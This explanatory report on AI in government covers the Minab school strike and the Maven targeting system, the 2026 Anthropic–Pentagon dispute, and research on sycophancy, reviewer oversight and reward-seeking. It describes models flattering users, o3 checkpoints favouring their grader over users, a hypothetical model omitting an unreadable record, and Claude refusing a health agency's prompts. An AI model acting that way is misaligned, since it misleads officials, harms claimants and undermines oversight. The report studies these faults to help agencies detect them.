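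The error came from an outdated database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains that the military had once classified the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the entry. According to the New York Times, the imagery was seven years old by the time of the strike.

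The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Commanders had a second chance to catch the error. CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. CNN's account is compatible with the Los Angeles Times account. The commanders may not have known that the building was a school, because the note was in the wrong tool, but if CNN's sources are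 right, they knew the information was old.

Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might also have exposed the error, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether commanders ordered vetting.

### Maven and the pace of targeting

The US military used AI in the campaign through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps select targets and that contained Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and this was the first war in which the US military had used AI for target selection on a large scale. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days.

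None of this establishes that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target. Even if one of them did, the model may not have made a mistake. If the official database listed the site as a naval base, software that used the database correctly would have proposed it as one. The rule-based Dutch tool Avola could go wrong in the same way, by correctly applying the law to an outdated fact.

The stronger argument for holding AI partly responsible is that it can generate targets faster than people can check them. If checking one target properly takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, or a day's work for more than 60 people. An army without enough reviewers must hire more, strike fewer targets or check less carefully. The Wall Street Journal warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. A military can become dependent on AI in this way on the first day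 of a war, much as the 30-day deadline made the Department of Veterans Affairs dependent on it for contract reviews.

The argument has gaps, however. The figure of 1,000 is for suggested targets, and planners may have vetted many of those sites before the war. Commanders in a hurry could also have taken targets straight from the old database without AI.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the military's original Maven project, blames the people in charge. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan helped bring AI into the military and may be inclined to defend it, but he also described a staffing problem that predates the software. He said that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A US official similarly told CNN that the failures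 went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

Some targeting experts instead want more use of AI. Software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would be cheap and might well have revealed the school, but only if somebody acted on the alert. CNN reported that the commanders had already bypassed alerts that the data was outdated. On present evidence, the outdated entry, the unconnected tool and the decision to go ahead explain the strike better than anything a model did.

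### An unfinished investigation

After a strike, the military carries out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all available intelligence to work out what happened. The military had not ordered this third stage for Minab by early July. CNN's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

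They suggested that the motive was connected to the same agency's 2025 finding that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities. That finding contradicted President Trump, and the agency's director later lost his job. An official told CNN instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a more thorough inquiry. One of the sources replied that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

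The independent investigator submitted a first report in April. By early July neither Congress nor the public had seen it, and the command in charge of the war had limited the investigators' interviews to a few officers. Some secrecy is normal during an investigation, but commanders were still launching strikes on Iran, and according to CNN's sources the interviews could have helped them avoid the same mistake. If other entries in the target database were equally old, the underlying problem that led to the strike on the school had not been fixed.

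### How intelligence differs from benefits

Auditors at the Department of Veterans Affairs could estimate how often automated death benefits went wrong by examining 160 cases. Decisions to board Chinese ships are too rare and unusual to yield an error rate, and an agency that has made ten good ones may just have been lucky. But such decisions often draw on many reports and records, which can be checked. The military can review a sample of its AI-assisted reports. It can also count how many entries in the target database rely on imagery more than five years old, which it could have done before the war.

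People harmed by a benefits agency usually find out and can sometimes appeal, even if the agency doesn't learn from its mistake. The crew of the Chinese ship could not contest a report they had never seen, and the children in Minab had no warning. In Birmingham, the advisory group reviewed the ban again because of public criticism and pressure from ministers, and it might not have done so for a less famous club.

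Secrecy also prevents checks by outsiders like the researcher who checked Deloitte's references and the reporters who studied Amsterdam's welfare model. The error about the West Ham match came to light after the police report leaked and newspapers questioned its contents. The ship incident became public only months later, when people told CNN about it. Agencies have good reasons to protect their sources, and the Birmingham report also contained sensitive intelligence that the police should have removed. But secrecy leaves more of the checking to people inside the agency, who may share the same assumptions.

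Urgency is a weaker excuse in these cases than it first appears. The police had three weeks between the advisory group's first decision and the match, and looking up a fixture takes a minute. Military officers sometimes have to act on partial evidence because a target such as a ship may leave, but the building in Minab could not move. Commanders can argue that opening strikes depend on surprise. That is a reason to hit important targets early, but also to check them before the war begins.

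Errors in benefits decisions usually do more harm the longer they continue. The entry for the Minab school was wrong for about seven years without hurting anyone, then all the harm came on one morning, and no refund or reassessment could undo it.

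## Experiments on sycophancy, human review and hidden misalignment

As of early December 2026, no public case shows a government harmed by a misaligned model. The invented football match and the misread cargo manifest have simpler explanations than misalignment, and the tool that flagged veterans' contracts mostly followed its prompt. This is only mildly reassuring, because a misaligned model could produce thousands of outputs that each look acceptable, and few agencies check for that.

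Experiments can separate faults that occur together in real cases. Researchers can ask a model the same question twice and change only the user's tone, which nobody can do with a decision an agency has already made. But most of the experiments involve exam questions, personal quarrels or simulated office work, so applying their results to a benefits office takes some care.

### How training on approval produces agreement

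Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to be useful, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving it too far from the base model.

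Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. When a user states a false belief, some of the model's possible answers endorse it and others correct it. Raters may prefer an endorsement because it feels supportive, or because they share the misconception. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher. In the idealized version of the training, the new probability of each answer follows this rule:

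new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose the base model agrees with a certain mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing scores one point higher than correcting it. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If correcting the mistake scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14% at β = 1.

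The effect also depends on how often the base model endorses the mistake before training. A base model that does so only 1% of the time would still do so less than 3% of the time after the same training at β = 1. The danger is greatest where the model is unsure, which in government probably includes questions of judgment, such as whether a jobseeker has made reasonable efforts.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a model produced several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. Training on approval therefore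 also teaches models to correct people, but not reliably.

The three researchers also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. An agency could create this situation by accident if caseworkers give a thumbs-up to the summaries they requested and liked, and the supplier trains the next version on those ratings.

Sycophancy has sources other than training on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, before and after the later stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the model's answer probabilities.

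The method measures how strongly a user's claim pushes the model separately from how confident the model was in its answer. If a model gives the right option a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, the right option's lead is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 8, or about 2.1. A claim for the wrong option changes the answer only if it removes that lead. A newer model may therefore change its answers less often because it is more confident, even though it gives users' claims as much weight as an older model does.

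Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving in to objections are separate behaviors. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a speaker described as unreliable. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied with a plain objection, whereas every model with later training was more likely to give in. If the objection named another answer, most of these models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

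These were small models answering exam questions, and an agency would probably buy a much larger one. Still, the results suggest that a senior official's note at the top of a file may influence the model's answer, as in the test of administrative decisions that found "authority sycophancy". They also suggest that when an official objects to an answer and gets a different one, the model may have changed it only because of the objection.

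### Models that take the user's side

The most widely reported experiments on sycophancy concern personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one had sent documents.

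The article reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread. It gives the gap on requests for advice as 48%. The underlying rates are in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. People affirmed the action in 39.1% of their clear answers, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 percentage points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

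The overall figure of 49% must also be in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by design because the researchers had selected posts that the forum condemned, and no number can be 51% higher than zero. For the harmful statements, 47% is the models' rate of affirmation, with no human answers for comparison. The 48-point gap on ordinary advice is the cleanest result.

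Even that gap depends on which replies are counted. The rates cover only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected what the user had done. For the requests for advice, this excluded 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 68.5% of human replies. If the preprint's counts are taken as a share of all replies, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and people about 12%. Models still affirm users roughly twice as often, but the gap shrinks to about 13 points. The researchers used the narrower measure because human checkers agreed well on clear cases and poorly on the others.

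Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. All participants rated their views on seven-point scales.

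| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The table shows the difference between people who got the sycophantic reply and those who got the critical one. The effects are smaller for real conflicts, where participants knew far more than the chatbot, but a one-point change on a seven-point scale is large for one conversation. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the system again.

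The live experiment had no neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behavior as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. The difference between them could come from flattery, criticism or both, so it exaggerates what an agency would gain by replacing a sycophantic model with a balanced one. The researchers tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

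Government officials seldom ask a chatbot whether they should apologize, but they do have to justify their decisions. An official who has refused a claim might ask a model whether the refusal was reasonable, become more certain that it was, and be less willing to reconsider when the claimant objects. The experiments make this plausible but don't show how often it would happen. Officials have less pride at stake because they are deciding about other people, but they may have a manager who dislikes reversals.

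Given these ratings, an agency that chooses between two models by asking its staff which one is more helpful may pick the more sycophantic one. Published scores may not help much. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that one benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers and another ranks it as the least. The first measures whether a model gives up a correct fact when challenged, and the second measures how it responds to people seeking advice.

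Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly accept a user's factual error. Only 16 covered models that favor a user's opinion more subtly, through framing or omission. The subtler kind may matter more in a case file, because a supervisor can check a false statement against the documents, but a summary that omits the claimant's best evidence may contain no false statement to check.

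### Asking for support for a settled view

The wording of an official's request also affects the answer. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into 10 matching statements. A question might ask whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and one of the statements would assert that it is. The statements varied in whether they expressed a plain claim, a belief or a conviction, used "I" or "the user", and were positive or negative.

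Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered all 440 prompts. Two of these models then graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults, with total scores ranging from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the full scale.

The scores also rose with the user's certainty. Most of the increase came between a plain statement and "I believe", and "I am convinced" added little more. First-person wording made the models slightly more sycophantic than wording about "the user".

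An official who has already made up their mind is likely to use the worst of these forms. They might write, "I am convinced this claimant lives with a partner. Summarize the evidence." The model may return a page about a shared address and a joint phone contract, and leave out the separate leases. The official's certainty has then shaped the record that a supervisor or tribunal will read. Asking "Does this claimant live with a partner, and what evidence points each way?" takes no extra effort and could produce a different summary.

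Software can turn a user's statement into a question automatically. Dubois and colleagues had one model do this and pass only the question to a second model, which answered it. This reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Using a single model for both steps worked less well, but still better than the instruction. An agency could build this step into its system, although the rewriting model would have to preserve every relevant fact.

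The experiment can't show how many official decisions would change. Its questions had no right answers and came with no documents, whereas in a real case a payslip on file might keep a model closer to the facts. Two of the tested models also graded responses, and they differed in how harshly they scored, although the statistical analysis accounted for this. GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the two newer models, so some of the problem may be shrinking.

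An agency can measure a model's sycophancy on its own cases. *SyPS* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same situation under different framings. In one, the user is "completely sure" of their approach, in another the user asks the model to say their view is reasonable, and a neutral prompt serves as the baseline. A benefits agency could run this test on a few hundred old files. If a confident note from a caseworker changes the model's recommendation in 8% of them, the agency has an estimate of sycophancy in its own work, which no general benchmark can provide.

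### How reviewers use advice

A bad summary or score does little harm if the reviewer notices the problem. People who doubt that reviewers will notice usually cite automation bias, but the evidence from public administration is more mixed than many discussions of AI oversight imply. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers' jobs. They saw a prediction about each teacher, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

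| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice fit a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes, for both sources |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Participants were no more likely to accept a prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. This counts against the idea that people simply obey computers, but it does not show that reviewers will catch a wrong prediction. Participants may have trusted both sources too much, which would produce the same result.

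The second experiment did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. This can undermine a fair model. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 honest people in each of two groups, and reviewers clear half of them in the group they trust but only a fifth in the group they suspect. That leaves 50 people in one group and 80 in the other under investigation. An audit of the model alone would miss this disparity because the model treats the groups equally.

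The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as people forget the scandal, or be absent in countries that never had one. But this explanation is untested. Civil servants may have been less prone to selective adherence all along, or more careful about how they answered the survey.

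Ben Green (2022), a researcher on algorithms and public policy, takes a harder line in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed oversight works, then submit that evidence to public review.

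Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even if his pessimism about reviewers is too general. Reviewers in Texas approved many of the Medicare requests that software had held back, so human review can change outcomes. But a rule that only requires human review does not distinguish those reviewers from ones who have 38 seconds per contract. The agency could test reviewers by inserting files with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch.

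Language models raise a further problem because they give arguments, not just numbers. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI-generated reply came from a person and told others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the source less and rated its replies lower when they were told it was AI, but sycophantic replies changed their views about as much in both cases. The effect was stronger for people who thought the source was objective.

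If this result carries over to agencies, labeling a summary as AI-written will do little to protect the reader. An official could distrust the tool and still be influenced by what it wrote. However, the participants were members of the public imagining themselves in a quarrel, and they had no file to check the reply against. A caseworker who has the original documents and time to consult them is in a better position.

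Experienced caseworkers sometimes resist software. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which child welfare workers overrode predictions they recognized as wrong or adjusted what they entered into the system. In their own project, the researchers used language tools at a large Canadian child welfare agency to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The agency hoped to avoid staying involved with families longer than necessary.

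The tools could identify progress and gaps in the work, but they missed developments in a case that took a social worker's training to recognize. Staff most wanted help with those developments. A tool like this is likely to be right on cases that staff could have handled quickly themselves, and they may then trust it on the hard cases too. That is a reasonable inference, but Moon and colleagues did not measure it or test whether caseworkers accept the tools' mistakes.

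### Tests of misalignment

Unlike sycophancy, which has a visible trigger in what the user wrote, misalignment may have none. Researchers therefore look for it by giving models tasks in which pursuing some other goal would require different behavior from what was intended.

One group of researchers tried to find out whose wishes a model serves. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and the grader may be a person, a program or another model. Developers hope the model learns to do what users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever earns a high score. The two goals lead to the same behavior as long as the grader and the users agree.

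In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would follow its grader or its users and developers when it believed they favored different behavior. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior favored by the grader more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to seek reward.

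A comparable fault could appear wherever an agency's checks differ from its legal duties. The Department of Veterans Affairs judged automated death benefit decisions against a checklist that did not cover whether the decision described the evidence properly. Its system followed fixed rules and had no goals, but a model trying to satisfy its grader might learn to write decisions that pass such a checklist and neglect whatever the checklist leaves out. The agency's quality scores would rise without revealing the problem.

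The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce the tendency, but it does not show that any model now in government has it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately used versions without safety training, and o3 is now an old model. They also had to give the models explicit beliefs about a conflict between graders and users. A model in a benefits office might never form such a belief, or might have learned during safety training to side with the user.

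If a model learned to please its grader, it might leave out problems that make its work look incomplete. Suppose it summarizes a disability claim when one of the medical records won't open. If it writes "no evidence of hearing loss" without mentioning the unreadable record, the official can't tell whether that record contained no evidence or was never read. The claimant may then receive a refusal that looks well founded. The omission would not prove misalignment, because a model can also lose track of a problem during a long task, but it harms the claimant either way. An agency can guard against both causes by having ordinary software list every document that failed to open.

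### Why checking single files can miss a bias

An auditor can find an unread medical record by comparing the summary with the file, but that comparison wouldn't reveal a slight bias in judgment. The hypothetical model whose training rewarded closing files calls borderline appeals weak slightly too often. If the agency receives 50,000 appeals a year and the model calls 22% of them weak when an unbiased rater would call 20% weak, 1,000 people a year get less attention than they should.

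Each rating is defensible by itself, so the agency has to compare proportions rather than read more files one at a time. It could randomly send some appeals to the model and others to trained employees, and count how many each rates as weak. A sample of 100 appeals each would be too small to show the difference, because the employees would rate about 20 as weak and the model about 22, and either number could easily be four higher or lower by chance.

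A standard formula gives the number of appeals needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For proportions of 20% and 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 appeals in each group.

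| Share the model rates as weak | Additional weak ratings a year | Appeals needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 500 | 25,600 |
| 22% | 1,000 | 6,500 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1,090 |
| 30% | 5,000 | 290 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of appeals needed to detect it, so detecting a bias of one percentage point would take more appeals than the agency receives in a year. A check of 200 appeals in each group, which many managers would consider thorough, has about an 8% chance of detecting the two-point bias.

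In a better design, employees rate the same appeals as the model without seeing its answers. Differences between easy and hard appeals then cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. Suppose the employees and the model would disagree on 10% of appeals by chance, half in each direction, and the bias adds another 2% in which only the model rates the appeal "weak". The agency could detect this with about 2,350 appeals. At half an hour per appeal, one person would need about 29 weeks of full-time work to rate them.

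If auditors suspect a particular cause, they can test for it much more efficiently. They could give the model the same appeal twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as how long the case would take to close. If nothing else makes the answers differ, about 400 appeals would be enough to find the two-point bias. No employee has to rate anything, but the test finds only the bias that the auditors thought to look for.

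Comparing the model's ratings with employees' ratings can reveal a bias nobody suspected, as long as the employees don't share it. The comparison requires employees who still know how to judge an appeal without the model and have time to judge thousands. An agency that has let those people go can count how many appeals its model rates as weak, but it has nothing to compare that number with.

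## What happens when a government tries to stop using a model

An agency that finds a bias in its model must still be able to stop using the model. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, after a dispute over what the military could do with it. Nobody had found a fault in Claude's work, so the episode tests how quickly a government can withdraw a model, but not how it responds to a dangerous one.

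### The dispute over permitted uses

The fullest public account of a government trying to stop using a model is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions built for national security work. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person making the decision.

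An appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives little detail about what the military did with Claude, mentioning only "various military operations".

In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The government held that a supplier should not decide how the military operates within the law. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reports.

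On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

### Hours for chatbots, six months for the military

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On March 5, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

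Within hours, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The ruling doesn't show how employees at these civilian agencies did their work afterward, or how much of it had depended on Claude.

The military's phase-out suggests that its systems were harder to change. The war with Iran began the day after the president's order, and American forces fought it with targeting software that contained Claude. An appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling meant the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude. The 180 days had run out more than three weeks earlier, so the removal was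 apparently unfinished, although the lawsuits may have slowed it.

The Pentagon's six-month deadline doesn't show how fast the military could have stopped using Claude in an emergency. Officials were objecting to a supplier's terms, not responding to wrong outputs. Six months would be a long time to keep using a model with a known fault, and if Claude had started to misidentify targets, commanders might have switched it off the same day and accepted the disruption.

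### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law meant to counter sabotage. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

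The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law. In April it declined to suspend that designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. In September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

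The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' military work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Neither result is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

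### What withdrawal cost

Judge Lin's ruling doesn't estimate what new software, retraining and lost work cost the government, but it does include some evidence from contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members faced "workflows thrown into disarray" and had to re-engineer products to keep their defense contracts. Those members have an interest in stopping such orders, but the complaint is plausible. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Replacement was possible in at least that case, though the ruling doesn't say how long it took or whether the new model worked as well.

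OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but getting a model into a classified system takes longer than signing a contract. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support classified projects, and the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone can use it. A supplier that already had clearance would still need its models tested, even though it could skip the vetting.

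The government also continued to deal with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official negotiating with the company wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. One would also expect it from a government that wants to drop a supplier but has trouble doing without its best products.

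### What a supplier can refuse or change

Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, although the Pentagon had first argued that it might. That ability would give a company enormous power over the state, but once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Even its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

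A supplier has more power over the next version, which it can refuse to sell or train to behave differently. The government came to rely on the second possibility, and the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation. At a hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge called the model "unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box".

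Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version and tests it first, and that it had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a harmful change. Lin added that the department had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The judges in Washington have a point about testing, since an agency may need thousands of cases to detect a small bias. But that difficulty applies to every supplier's models, so it is a better argument for caution about language models in general than for excluding one company. The remaining question is whether the department had good reason to trust Anthropic less than its competitors, and the two courts disagree about that.

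A supplier's choices can interfere with government work even when the supplier isn't hostile. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this. An agency with no other way to do the work would have had to wait for the fix.

The government also has power over its suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company facing such a loss may drop a restriction that it considers necessary for safety. The government would then have a more obedient supplier, but that supplier might tell it less about what the model does badly.

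Because installed models do not change, Anthropic has to train a replacement to fix a fault in a Claude model, rather than send out a patch as a software company would. The department must then test and approve the replacement. Until then, the agency can restrict what the model does, add checks, return to an older version or stop using it. If stopping would be too disruptive, the agency has to accept some of the errors.

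### Lock-in, lost skill and lost records

Three things can keep an agency from stopping its use of a model. One is technical lock-in, where other systems depend on a particular model. A program that uses a language model sends it instructions and needs the answer in a certain form. Developers adjust the instructions until that model handles them well. A rival model may handle the same instructions differently, so developers have to test every task again after a switch. Contracts can have a similar effect, and were the reason the tool for canceling veterans' contracts ran on an outdated model.

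Agencies can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Fourie and colleagues warn of this loss but do not measure it, and the dispute over Claude provides no measurements either. There is firmer evidence of staff losses, such as the recent departures of contracting staff and claims examiners from the Department of Veterans Affairs. An agency loses employees' skills as soon as they leave, but these departures don't show that AI weakened anyone's skills.

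The third obstacle is missing records of how the work was done and where the model was used. On March 2, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The instruction was sensible, but it suggests that the department had no complete list of its dependencies. Fourie and colleagues note that suppliers often switch on AI features by default, so officials may not know that they rely on a model. An agency also needs its old procedures, including the unwritten exceptions that experienced staff knew. If nobody kept a record of these, new employees will have to work them out from past decisions, some of which the model may have made.

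### A second supplier

A second supplier is the most direct protection against a dispute like the one over Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, which made his threat to leave more credible. An agency that keeps two suppliers has to pay for another contract, test both models on every important task and keep its software working with each. The second model helps catch errors only if the agency runs both on the same cases and sends any disagreements to staff.

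How well that works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions a year and each model gets 4% of them wrong.

| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | Wrong decisions on which both agree | Disagreements for staff to check |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (chance alone) | 160 | 7,680 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 75% | 3,000 | 2,000 |

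If the errors are independent, the comparison would expose all but 160 of each model's 4,000 mistakes. At 15 minutes per disagreement, the checks would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. If the second model repeats three quarters of the first one's errors, 3,000 wrong decisions would go through. Staff would see far fewer disagreements, and managers could easily take that to mean the decisions were good.

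These rates are hypothetical, but rival models do share some faults. In the experiments on personal advice, every model showed sycophancy, whichever company had made it, so an agency that changed suppliers to escape it might gain little. Two models that read the same outdated database will also give the same wrong answer, even if they were trained differently.

### Manual fallbacks and the right to inspect

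Amsterdam could drop its fraud model easily because its caseworkers still knew how to choose which applications to investigate. But keeping enough staff to do all of a model's work by hand is expensive. An agency that receives 50,000 appeals a year, each needing half an hour, would have to employ about 15 people to handle them all, which would cancel most of the savings from the model.

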